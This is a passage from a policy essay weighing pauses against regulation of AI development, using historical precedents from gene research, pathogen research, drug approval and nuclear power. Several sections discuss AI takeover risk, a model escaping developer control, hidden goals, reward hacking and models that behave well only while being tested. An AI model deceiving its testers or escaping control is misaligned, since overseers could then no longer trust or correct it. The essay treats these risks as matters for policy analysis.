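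Some researchers with less dangerous projects also had to stop. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) quotes a virologist who had to halt all his laboratory's work on seasonal flu, and another whose grant for work on a low-risk strain was on hold for a few months. A third cut back her work with dangerous pathogens in 2015, but two years later police came to her laboratory to confiscate weakened viruses. She says her university eventually acknowledged that these viruses weren't dangerous.

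The pause lasted 38 months. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services replaced it with a framework that required funding agencies to refer a proposal for extra review if they could "reasonably" expect it to involve an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Collins didn't think this change was very significant. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a critic of the research, called it "a small step forward".

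Reviewers examined very few projects under the framework. *Research Reviews*, from ASPR, the department's office for emergency preparedness, lists four. The pause had interrupted two of them, and reviewers approved both after asking for changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits. The other two were referred in 2019 and 2024, and reviewers rejected the dangerous parts of each.

Four may be a reasonable number, since perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do the riskiest work. But GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit for Congress, found that the department had never defined "reasonably anticipated", so agencies could interpret it differently and nobody could be sure they were referring everything they should. The Congressional Research Service found no public figures on how many researchers withdrew a proposal once it went to review. If many did, the framework prevented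 more research than the list suggests.

The best-known dispute about these limits concerns a US-funded study of bat coronaviruses that involved the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Some people argue that both the pause and the framework should have covered the study, but NIH maintains that it did not meet the criteria for either.

Reviews could also be slow. One team applied for funding in February 2022 to study mutations in a weakened Covid virus. According to Undark, reviewers rejected the proposal in July 2024, partly because the results might no longer be useful after so long.

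The United States is now in a second pause, which began before anyone had written the rules that were supposed to end it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new policy within 120 days, and NIH suspended funding in June. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis and other diseases, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among the more than 40 suspended. The government missed the 120-day deadline, which the Heritage Foundation criticized in *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*.

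The policy finally appeared on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) permanently bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. An independent body must review borderline proposals, if possible within 90 days, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance and set up the reviews, which they must do by mid-January 2027. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the definitions are too broad and will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

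It is hard to say whether any of this made people safer, because nobody seems to have measured whether the pauses prevented accidents or just moved the work elsewhere. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found broad agreement that the research is risky but none on how far it has directly led to vaccines or treatments. According to CSET, researchers with US affiliations contributed to about half of the publications in the wider field between 2000 and mid-2022, so American rules alone would leave a lot of research untouched. American funding does have some reach abroad, though, and the first pause held up bird flu proposals by Ron Fouchier, who works in the Netherlands.

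### Drug approval

The evidence on drugs is better, because economists can count new medicines and measure how long officials take to approve them. The United States had required proof of safety since 1938, and a cautious reviewer used that requirement to keep thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, off the American market. The scandal helped pass the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, although their main new requirement was proof that a drug works. The amendments also gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more control over clinical trials and removed the time limit on its decisions, as *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) explains.

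The economist Sam Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared each year without the 1962 amendments, and attributed a large drop to them. Companies introduced an average of 43 effective new drugs a year in the decade before 1962 and 16 in the decade after, according to Econlib. Peltzman (1973) estimated that the net harm to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their drug spending.

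Approvals also took longer. In the late 1950s, the FDA took about seven months on average. By the end of the 1970s it took 34 months, although the legal limit was still six, according to Wardell's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*. Some drugs that patients abroad had used safely for years were unavailable to Americans.

Defenders of the FDA instead argued that the drop came because researchers had already made the easy discoveries. That may be partly true, but the number of new drugs fell much more sharply in the United States than in the rest of the world. Peltzman's figures are still uncertain, since he had to use only 14 years of data to predict what a changing industry would otherwise have done.

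The Cato Institute (2024), which favours less regulation, knows of no published study showing that drugs are safer now than in the thalidomide era. This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because a lack of studies doesn't show that safety failed to improve, and the 1962 law was mainly about whether drugs work. The law had a clear effect on that. When the FDA reviewed more than 3,000 products it had approved before 1962, it judged about 1,000 ineffective. Patients who stopped taking those saved money and may have switched to something better.

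A restriction can also remain long after people should have reconsidered it. Grace's example is the FDA's ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s even though the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. A vaccine might not have worked, but the ban prevented researchers from testing one in people.

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act to speed up drug approval without lowering the standard of evidence. Drug companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and the agency aims to decide by set dates. Congressional auditors reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. Much of the earlier delay had therefore come from a shortage of staff rather than from the standard itself.

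Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs the FDA approved under the new system and later withdrew as unsafe had taken at most 56,000 years. Even the lowest estimate of the benefit and the highest estimate of the harm give patients a net gain of 84,000 years.

But deadlines may have caused some bad decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found, also in 2008, that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. The auditors had found only a small rise in safety withdrawals, from 3.1% of new drugs in the eight years before the fees to 3.5% in the eight years after.

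### Nuclear power

Critics of AI regulation often cite nuclear power as an industry that safety rules ruined. American reactors did become slow and expensive to build. Construction took five or six years around 1970 and often more than ten by the late 1980s. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times the original estimates.

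The industry also went through a pause after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences. It allowed new plants to load fuel and run tests at low power from February 1980, and granted the next full-power licence that August. In the meantime it introduced tougher requirements for operator training, control rooms and emergency plans. Companies with half-built plants had to redesign and sometimes rebuild parts of them while paying interest on existing loans.

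Researchers disagree about how much of the total cost increase regulation explains. In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT analyzed five decades of construction data and found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, caused over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings, which keep radiation in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, partly because of safety rules and partly because workers became much less productive. These causes are hard to separate because a new safety rule can itself require more supervision and leave workers waiting for a revised design.

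Some of nuclear power's problems in the United States began before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Utilities eventually cancelled every American reactor they had ordered between 1974 and the accident. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and high interest rates made long projects very expensive.

In 2016, Jessica Lovering and colleagues compared reactor construction costs in seven countries and found that costs rose much less in many of them than in the United States, and fell in South Korea. If they are right, a country can regulate reactors without costs rising as sharply as they did in the United States, perhaps by building the same design repeatedly. Critics replied that the comparison left out interest during construction, which is a large part of the cost when a project is late.

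No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, and the new training and equipment probably helped. But strict rules can cause harm outside the industry. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, shut down two large nuclear plants over safety concerns. Edson Severnini found in 2017 that coal plants replaced most of the lost electricity and increased air pollution, and that babies in the most affected places weighed less at birth. Production shifted to this dirtier technology even though nobody can move a reactor abroad to escape a regulator.

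### How the pauses ended

| Case | Length of pause | Rules that followed | Delay from the rules | Effect on safety | Where work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 7 months | Guidelines in 1976 | Modest, and soon reduced | Unknown; the danger may have been small | A little abroad or to methods with lighter rules |
| Pathogens, 2014 | 38 months | Review of a few projects | Over two years in one case | Unknown | Not measured |
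| Pathogens, 2025 | 18 months so far | Funding ban, not yet fully in force | Too early to say | Too early to say | Not measured |
| Drugs | None | Proof that drugs work | Large until the 1990s | Fewer useless drugs; effect on harm disputed | New drugs often reached other countries first |
| Nuclear power | 11 months for tests, 17 for full power | Stricter training, equipment and planning | Large, but causes disputed | Probably better | Partly to coal |

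Each of the completed pauses ended when people agreed on a procedure for continuing, not because somebody had proved that the technology was safe. Supporters of an AI pause often want it to last until developers know how to control more capable systems. If politicians treat AI as they treated these technologies, they may end the pause once an agency and a review process exist, even if developers still don't know how to control those systems. A law could make this less likely by stating what researchers must demonstrate before work resumes.

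A pause also seems to go better when people have planned the work that will end it. Berg's group asked for a conference and guidelines in the same letter that called for the moratorium. In 2014 the government promised a policy without a firm date, and in 2025 it set a date and missed it. Three technologies are too few to prove a rule, and recombinant DNA may have been an easier problem. Still, missing a deadline had little effect on the government, while the researchers lost their funding. An expiry date would shift the consequences of delay to the government, though an unprepared government might then have to let dangerous work resume.

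### Where AI is similar and where it differs

Only a few organisations develop frontier AI or do the riskiest pathogen research, so inspectors could identify all of them. But the United States paused that pathogen research by withholding funding, and AI companies raise their own money. The government has little control even over pathogen research that it doesn't fund. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) says that no overarching federal law on laboratory safety carries enforceable penalties, and that policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research. To pause frontier AI, the United States would need an enforceable law that covers privately funded work, which it still doesn't have for engineered viruses.

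The commercial rewards of AI make a voluntary moratorium like Berg's much less likely to hold. In 1974 most of the people who could do the experiments worked at universities, and Genentech didn't exist. Within four years, researchers racing to make insulin were looking for ways around the rules. AI companies are already competing for far more money. Large rewards are less of a problem for licensing. Drug companies also stand to earn billions, but they wait for approval because they can't legally sell a drug without it. The same restriction would work on an AI company that wanted to release a model, but not on one that mainly wanted to use it for its own research.

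Drug regulators can also learn from mistakes in ways that AI regulators may not be able to. The FDA can approve a drug, watch for side effects and withdraw it if necessary, and patients stop taking it. That is part of why faster approval did more good than harm. The same approach would suit AI systems that give bad medical advice, but not a model that could escape its developer's control, because such a model, like an engineered virus, might be impossible to withdraw.

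The nuclear comparison probably exaggerates what regulation would cost AI companies. A utility that had spent six years building a reactor couldn't easily adapt it to a new rule. An AI company trains a new model every few months, so it can often wait until the next model to make the required changes. A rule change during a large training run would still be expensive, which is a good reason to announce new requirements in advance.

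The biggest difference from other technologies is that AI speeds up its own development. Delaying a drug by a year harms the patients who needed it but rarely delays later drugs, whereas delaying an AI model can also delay its successors. Delays therefore hurt AI companies more and are more effective at slowing them down.

The speed of AI development also leaves officials less time to write the rules. They needed 16 months after Asilomar to publish guidelines and over three years to produce the pathogen framework, but viruses and cloning methods didn't change much in the meantime. If AI companies kept working while officials spent 16 months on a rulebook, several generations of models could appear before it was finished, and the first tests it required might already be too easy.

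## Whether regulation or slowdown does more

Officials need time to write rules for AI, and companies may waste that time unless rules tell them how to use it. People who accept both points can still disagree about which policy to push for first. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists three abilities that people need to develop advanced AI safely: making new capabilities safe, judging how dangerous they are, and holding development back when necessary. Testing rules mainly help with judging danger, and speed limits mainly help with holding back development. Under either policy, someone still has to do the research that makes models safe.

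### Regulation first

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that AI companies say in advance which dangerous abilities would require which protections, and stop development if those protections weren't ready. He didn't expect all companies to do this well unless governments required it. Under such rules, development stops only when a danger appears that nobody has dealt with, so people who doubt the danger lose little by agreeing.

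Christiano guessed that very good policies of this kind might cut the risk tenfold. A reader objected that the main uncertainty was how hard alignment would be, and that a few years' pause couldn't change the odds so much. The reader expected even a strong international treaty to lower the risk only from about 60% to 50%. Christiano answered that if alignment turned out to be extremely hard, good rules would require a much longer pause, and that his estimate assumed international regulation. His regulation-first approach therefore includes a slowdown, possibly a very long one, and differs from an immediate pause mainly in when the slowdown starts.

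Paul Christiano now thinks that AI companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their model weights and research secrets, as he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026 (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If nobody slows down, he sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. He puts the risk of an AI takeover during that year closer to 10% than to 1%. His 2023 plan relied on people noticing the danger early and responding to it, but he now thinks risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for that. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking as a private citizen.

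Karpf cares more about who sets the pace of AI development than about how fast it should be. In his view, regulation determines which uses of a technology are profitable, and the worst outcomes are likely when a few unrestrained companies race for customers and investors. If companies ran a slowdown themselves, they would still have the same reasons to race when it ended.

Targeted rules also spare harmless work. A test of whether models can help with biological weapons delays only the models that fail it, while a cap on research compute also slows medical research. Amodei has advised governments to "intervene as surgically as possible", according to Lawfare, and to step in mainly where companies can't solve a problem on their own. This approach works best when officials know which risks to target.

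### Slowdown first

Scher and colleagues don't think officials know enough to regulate superintelligence safely. An ordinary safety standard requires companies to do something that engineers know will work, such as building a wall to a certain thickness. Nobody knows how to align superintelligence, so a regulator couldn't write such a standard for it, and a licence would show only that the company had tried to align it.

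They would also stop before a model fails a test, because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for resuming. For example, alignment researchers might need a years-long record of solving problems, and experts would have to agree that their methods work. Somebody would have to decide whether researchers had met these conditions, so even this plan eventually needs a regulator who can judge safety.

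Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that regulating too much does far less harm than regulating too little, and that badly designed rules will often just slow AI by accident. This is a good reason not to wait for a perfect limit on the speed of AI development, but it is a weaker defence of a badly designed rule for approving models, which could approve a dangerous model instead of delaying a safe one.

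Supporters of a slowdown disagree about whether a company should stop alone. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes campaigns that focus on getting companies to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He also thinks the two camps differ less in practice than they first appear to.

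*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a more limited version, in which a company would stop capability research on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals didn't follow. Irving doubts that it would be easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do, because companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence about one another. His own plan also needs such evidence, but only when the company decides whether to resume. By then the company has lost part of its lead, but it has tested whether anyone will follow.

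### Both, in different amounts

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want rules and a slowdown. Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators, and agrees that the government should be able to block a model. He expects huge problems with that power, but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much to slow down. Amodei would let development continue under limits. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research but go as slowly as the United States could without losing.

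This stems from a disagreement about how long alignment will take. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, and that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks reducing the risks that far would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Rules and a modest slowdown at home might be enough if Amodei is right, but would mostly provide time to negotiate if Lifland is.

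Neither estimate is based on measurement. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. But nobody can show that the work will take a decade either. This uncertainty is a reason to prefer rules that let a slowdown last longer if the research goes badly.

### Making society more resilient

A third group would put most of its effort into resilience. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call it the most neglected defence against AI's dangers in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think society can rely only on keeping dangerous abilities away from people who might misuse them. Hospitals, for example, need to be able to work when their computers fail, and software companies need to fix security holes faster.

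Kapoor and colleagues take AI seriously as a transformative technology, but expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI's capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, and rejected treating it as a separate species. Kapoor and colleagues think the AI industry and some of its strongest critics make the same mistake of assuming that capabilities alone will determine what happens.

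Kapoor and colleagues favor reforming institutions over protecting them from change. For example, clinical trials may keep new drugs from patients for years even if AI discovers them quickly. They would ask whether computer simulations could speed up the testing. They accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, but don't want preserving the status quo to become a goal in itself.

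*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that AI adoption in American critical infrastructure is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks. This supports the call for more work on resilience. It is also a reason to slow AI development, since the people who run power grids and water systems need time to do that work.

Scher and colleagues doubt that defences can always keep up with attacks. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may take far fewer resources to carry out than to prevent. Even where defences eventually catch up, there may be a dangerous period when AI can attack systems that nobody has yet strengthened. Rules that restrict access to the most capable models could reduce the risk during that period.

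Resilience probably helps less against an AI system that is far more capable than the people defending themselves, because the system could search for whatever they had missed. Kapoor and colleagues have some evidence that AI isn't close to building such systems alone. They asked AI agents to do open-ended research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. But AI can speed up researchers even if it can't write good papers alone, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled suggests this is happening. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which could give early warning if they are wrong.

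### The lives that a delay could cost

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine, delaying it will lead to more deaths like his, and slower economic growth will keep some people poor for longer.

About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of roughly 8 billion. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 6 million more deaths. The delay would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.075 percentage points. Even if AI would prevent every death, a cut of 0.75 points would be enough.

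This threshold is low. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a year's delay, if used well, would meet it even with a starting risk of 5%. The calculation leaves out illness and poverty, which would raise the threshold, and future generations, which would lower it. It also assumes that the delay prevents some catastrophes and doesn't just postpone them. Someone who thinks the extra time would achieve nothing should oppose the delay, however high the risk is.

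The calculation would also change if the delay might become permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on huge investment, and that a pause would probably scare investors away for a long time. In wolajacy's view, never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, because everyone alive today would die without it. If a pause had a 5% chance of becoming permanent, someone who thought a permanent pause was as bad as extinction would want the pause to cut extinction risk by at least 5 percentage points.

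Grace thinks such a long stop is unlikely, because people probably won't forget about a technology that could do so much good. Earlier collapses in AI funding, known as AI winters, did end. Investors might also be less alarmed by a slowdown that let companies keep selling their existing models.

### What people would do with the extra time

Amodei objected to a pause in 2023 on the grounds that trying to align later AI by studying the models of the time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He is probably right about alignment research. Nobody could have learned from GPT-4 how 1,200 agents would organise an attack through a message board. Grace had already discussed a general version of the idea in 2022. If safety work is most useful just before dangerous AI arrives, the best strategy might be to get as close to that point as possible and then stop,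 but this works only if people know how close they are.

His objection is weaker for other uses of the time. When the Future of Life Institute published its letter in March 2023, no government had an institute for testing frontier models, and the EU AI Act wasn't yet law. Officials could have used six months to work on both, and companies could have improved their security. In June 2026 Amodei himself worried that early government action was at least a year behind AI's progress. An earlier slowdown might have narrowed that gap, although governments might have done nothing while models still seemed harmless.

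How much researchers can learn now depends on whether lessons from today's models apply to much more capable ones. According to Patel, Christiano expects some current methods to help for the next few generations. One is fixing *reward hacks*, the tricks a model uses to earn a high score without doing the task properly. But Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence.

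Christiano hopes that AI systems will find a solution themselves as they improve. Scher and colleagues think relying on that would be an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. If so, a year of experiments could make the next few models safer without showing anyone how to control superintelligence. The added safety would still be worth having, but it wouldn't be a reason to return to full-speed development afterwards.

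Some uses of a pause are easier to check than others. Suppose a company pauses until its weights are secure. Outsiders can hire skilled attackers to try to steal them, and a successful theft proves that the company isn't ready. A failed attempt is useful evidence of security, though a foreign intelligence service might still succeed. Alignment is harder to test because a model that detects a test may behave well only until it ends. A security condition is therefore a more practical basis for ending a pause, though it addresses only part of the danger.

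### Whether rules can keep up

Even a mild slowdown can make regulation more effective. New York's RAISE Act, for example, will take effect about 18 months after the legislature passed it. A company that trains a better model every three months would train six in that time. If rules halved its pace, it would train three, and the law would be less out of date when it took effect.

Some rules go out of date faster than others. Tests for dangerous hacking ability need new questions as models improve, while a 90-day waiting period can stay the same for years. Grace lists the objection that regulators don't understand advanced AI, partly because it doesn't exist yet and so nobody does. This is a serious problem for officials who have to decide whether a model is safe, but less so for those who only have to check when a company started using it. An agency can update outdated details faster than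 Congress can, though letting it do so gives officials more discretion.

Leicht expects the government to try some form of pacing AI development soon, whether or not anyone has prepared for it. Self-improving AI may alarm policymakers, or further incidents may force them to act. If he is right, even people who prefer targeted rules have a reason to help design limits on the pace of development now.

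### When weak rules create false confidence

People have worried that safety rules will reassure the public too much since companies first introduced their frameworks. One commenter on Christiano's 2023 post worried that the public would hear "responsible scaling policy" as a promise that it was "maximally safe to keep pushing ahead". Christiano partly agreed, because he thought it would be hard to call a company responsible even if it reduced its risk of causing human extinction to 1%. Westover fears that safety cases would also reassure people too much and calls this "safetywashing".

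A weak rule can be worse than none if it leads companies to relax their own checks. Suppose a company would hold back 30% of its dangerous models on its own, and official tests catch 20% of the dangerous models they examine. If the two checks work independently, they stop 44% in total, because the tests catch another 14% that the company misses. If the company stops checking and relies on the tests, they stop only 20%, fewer than the company would have stopped without the law.

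Rules that require disclosure are less likely to have this effect, because they don't ask an official to declare anything safe. Disclosure also lets outsiders criticise a company's risk assessment, as METR did with Anthropic's August risk report. Under a permission law, an official could announce that the evidence so far didn't justify blocking a model, which is more accurate than certifying that the model is safe.

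Weak rules can also use up political support. Legislators who have just passed an AI law may feel they have dealt with the problem, even if the law only requires reports. But a reporting law also gives the next legislature better information. Company frameworks have had similarly mixed results. They revealed which promises companies were willing to make, but Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause even if other companies did not.

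### Whether support for a slowdown would last

Leicht describes support for pacing in Washington and San Francisco as a fragile consensus that grows and shrinks by the week. He fears that a pause would prove to be a blunder if companies later resumed in a worse position. A government that used up its political support on a pause before preparing any rules might have nothing to replace the pause with.

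In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discussed whether it was time to pause AI development. Erdil thinks there is about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself rapidly without more chips and new real-world data. Kokotajlo expects people to lose control of AI within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

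The episode's subtitle gives one reason to wait: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Erdil estimates a roughly four-in-five chance that such an explosion won't happen before 2029. People who had made sacrifices for a pause in 2027 and seen no danger might refuse a second one when it was needed. But by Kokotajlo's estimate, a government that waited until 2029 would probably be too late.

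The disagreement about when to pause may matter less than how an early pause affects later ones. If people will tolerate only one pause, it is important to save it for the right moment. But an early slowdown could make the next one easier, because inspectors would already know how to count chips and companies would have tested their procedures. A mild limit that companies can accept for years builds that experience without using up much patience.

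Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on more than Patel expected. Neither thought the gap between 20% and 50% was huge, and both wanted a plan that makes sense in either case. They also thought the United States should stop antagonising China if safe superintelligence may require a treaty. Someone who rejects a pause today can therefore still support preparing for one. That preparation would mostly consist of the same auditing, security and measurement that a regulator needs.

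### Two dangers under four policies

The value of each policy depends on the danger. Here, "rules" means mandatory tests and safeguards before both release and internal use, with outside evaluators to check them. "Delay" means a one-year limit on capability gains, with no requirement to use the time for safety.

A company might release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Without regulation or a slowdown, the company chooses its own safeguards and may skip some in response to a rival's release. Regulation can require it to block dangerous requests, verify the identities of its most trusted users, and withdraw the model if the safeguards fail. A slowdown alone postpones the next model and gives health agencies time to prepare, if they use it, but existing models stay on sale with whatever safeguards they already have. With both policies, defenders get the safeguards and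 the extra time.

The other danger is a model that escapes its developer's control while doing AI research inside the company. Without either policy, the company may put the model to work on its successor the day after training ends. Rules can require isolation, monitoring and incident reports, which would catch careless mistakes like those at OpenAI, but officials can't yet tell whether a very capable model has hidden goals. A slowdown postpones such a model, though the company may spend the extra year on products and then face the same problem. With both policies, a rule can reserve compute for safety research, and that research can improve officials' tests.

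This example uses invented numbers to show how the policies interact. Suppose the chance of a misuse catastrophe is 10%, and that rules would prevent four fifths of these catastrophes and a year's delay would prevent one fifth. Suppose also that the chance of losing control of AI is 20%, and that either policy alone would prevent one fifth of these cases. With both policies, the research that the rules require halves the chance of losing control to 10%, and better tests then prevent three fifths of the remaining cases.

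| Policy | Chance of misuse catastrophe | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 20% |
| Rules alone | 2% | 16% |
| Delay alone | 8% | 16% |
| Both | 1.6% | 4% |

For misuse, the two policies are partly *substitutes*, so each is less valuable when the other is in place. Delay removes 2 percentage points of risk by itself but only 0.4 when added to regulation. For loss of control, they are *complements*, so each is more valuable when the other is in place. Each removes 4 points by itself, but together they remove 16.

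The second result depends on what the research achieves. If the extra year produced no better tests and no more safety than delay alone, the chance of losing control with both policies would be 12.8%. Together, the policies would then reduce the risk by slightly less than the sum of their separate reductions. The case for combining them therefore depends on rules that make companies do useful safety research, and on that research succeeding.

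Foreign competition could also change the result for misuse. If a foreign company released an open model six months after an equally capable American one, American safeguards would protect people mainly during those six months. Defenders would then have a greater need for time to prepare, but an American slowdown would give them that time only if it also slowed the foreign company, for example by leaving it less to copy.

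### When one policy can replace the other

If a rule requiring developers to get permission is strict enough to act as a pause, separately slowing development of the same models adds very little. A complete halt makes tests of new models unnecessary, because there won't be any new models, but existing models still need rules because they can be stolen or misused by customers.

Permission rules can also miss the research behind a model. Westover points out that someone could steal a company's new algorithms even if the company never builds a dangerous model with them. A law that covers only finished models would not slow that research. Better security or a limit on the research would reduce the danger. Security takes time to build, so Christiano wants the limit first.
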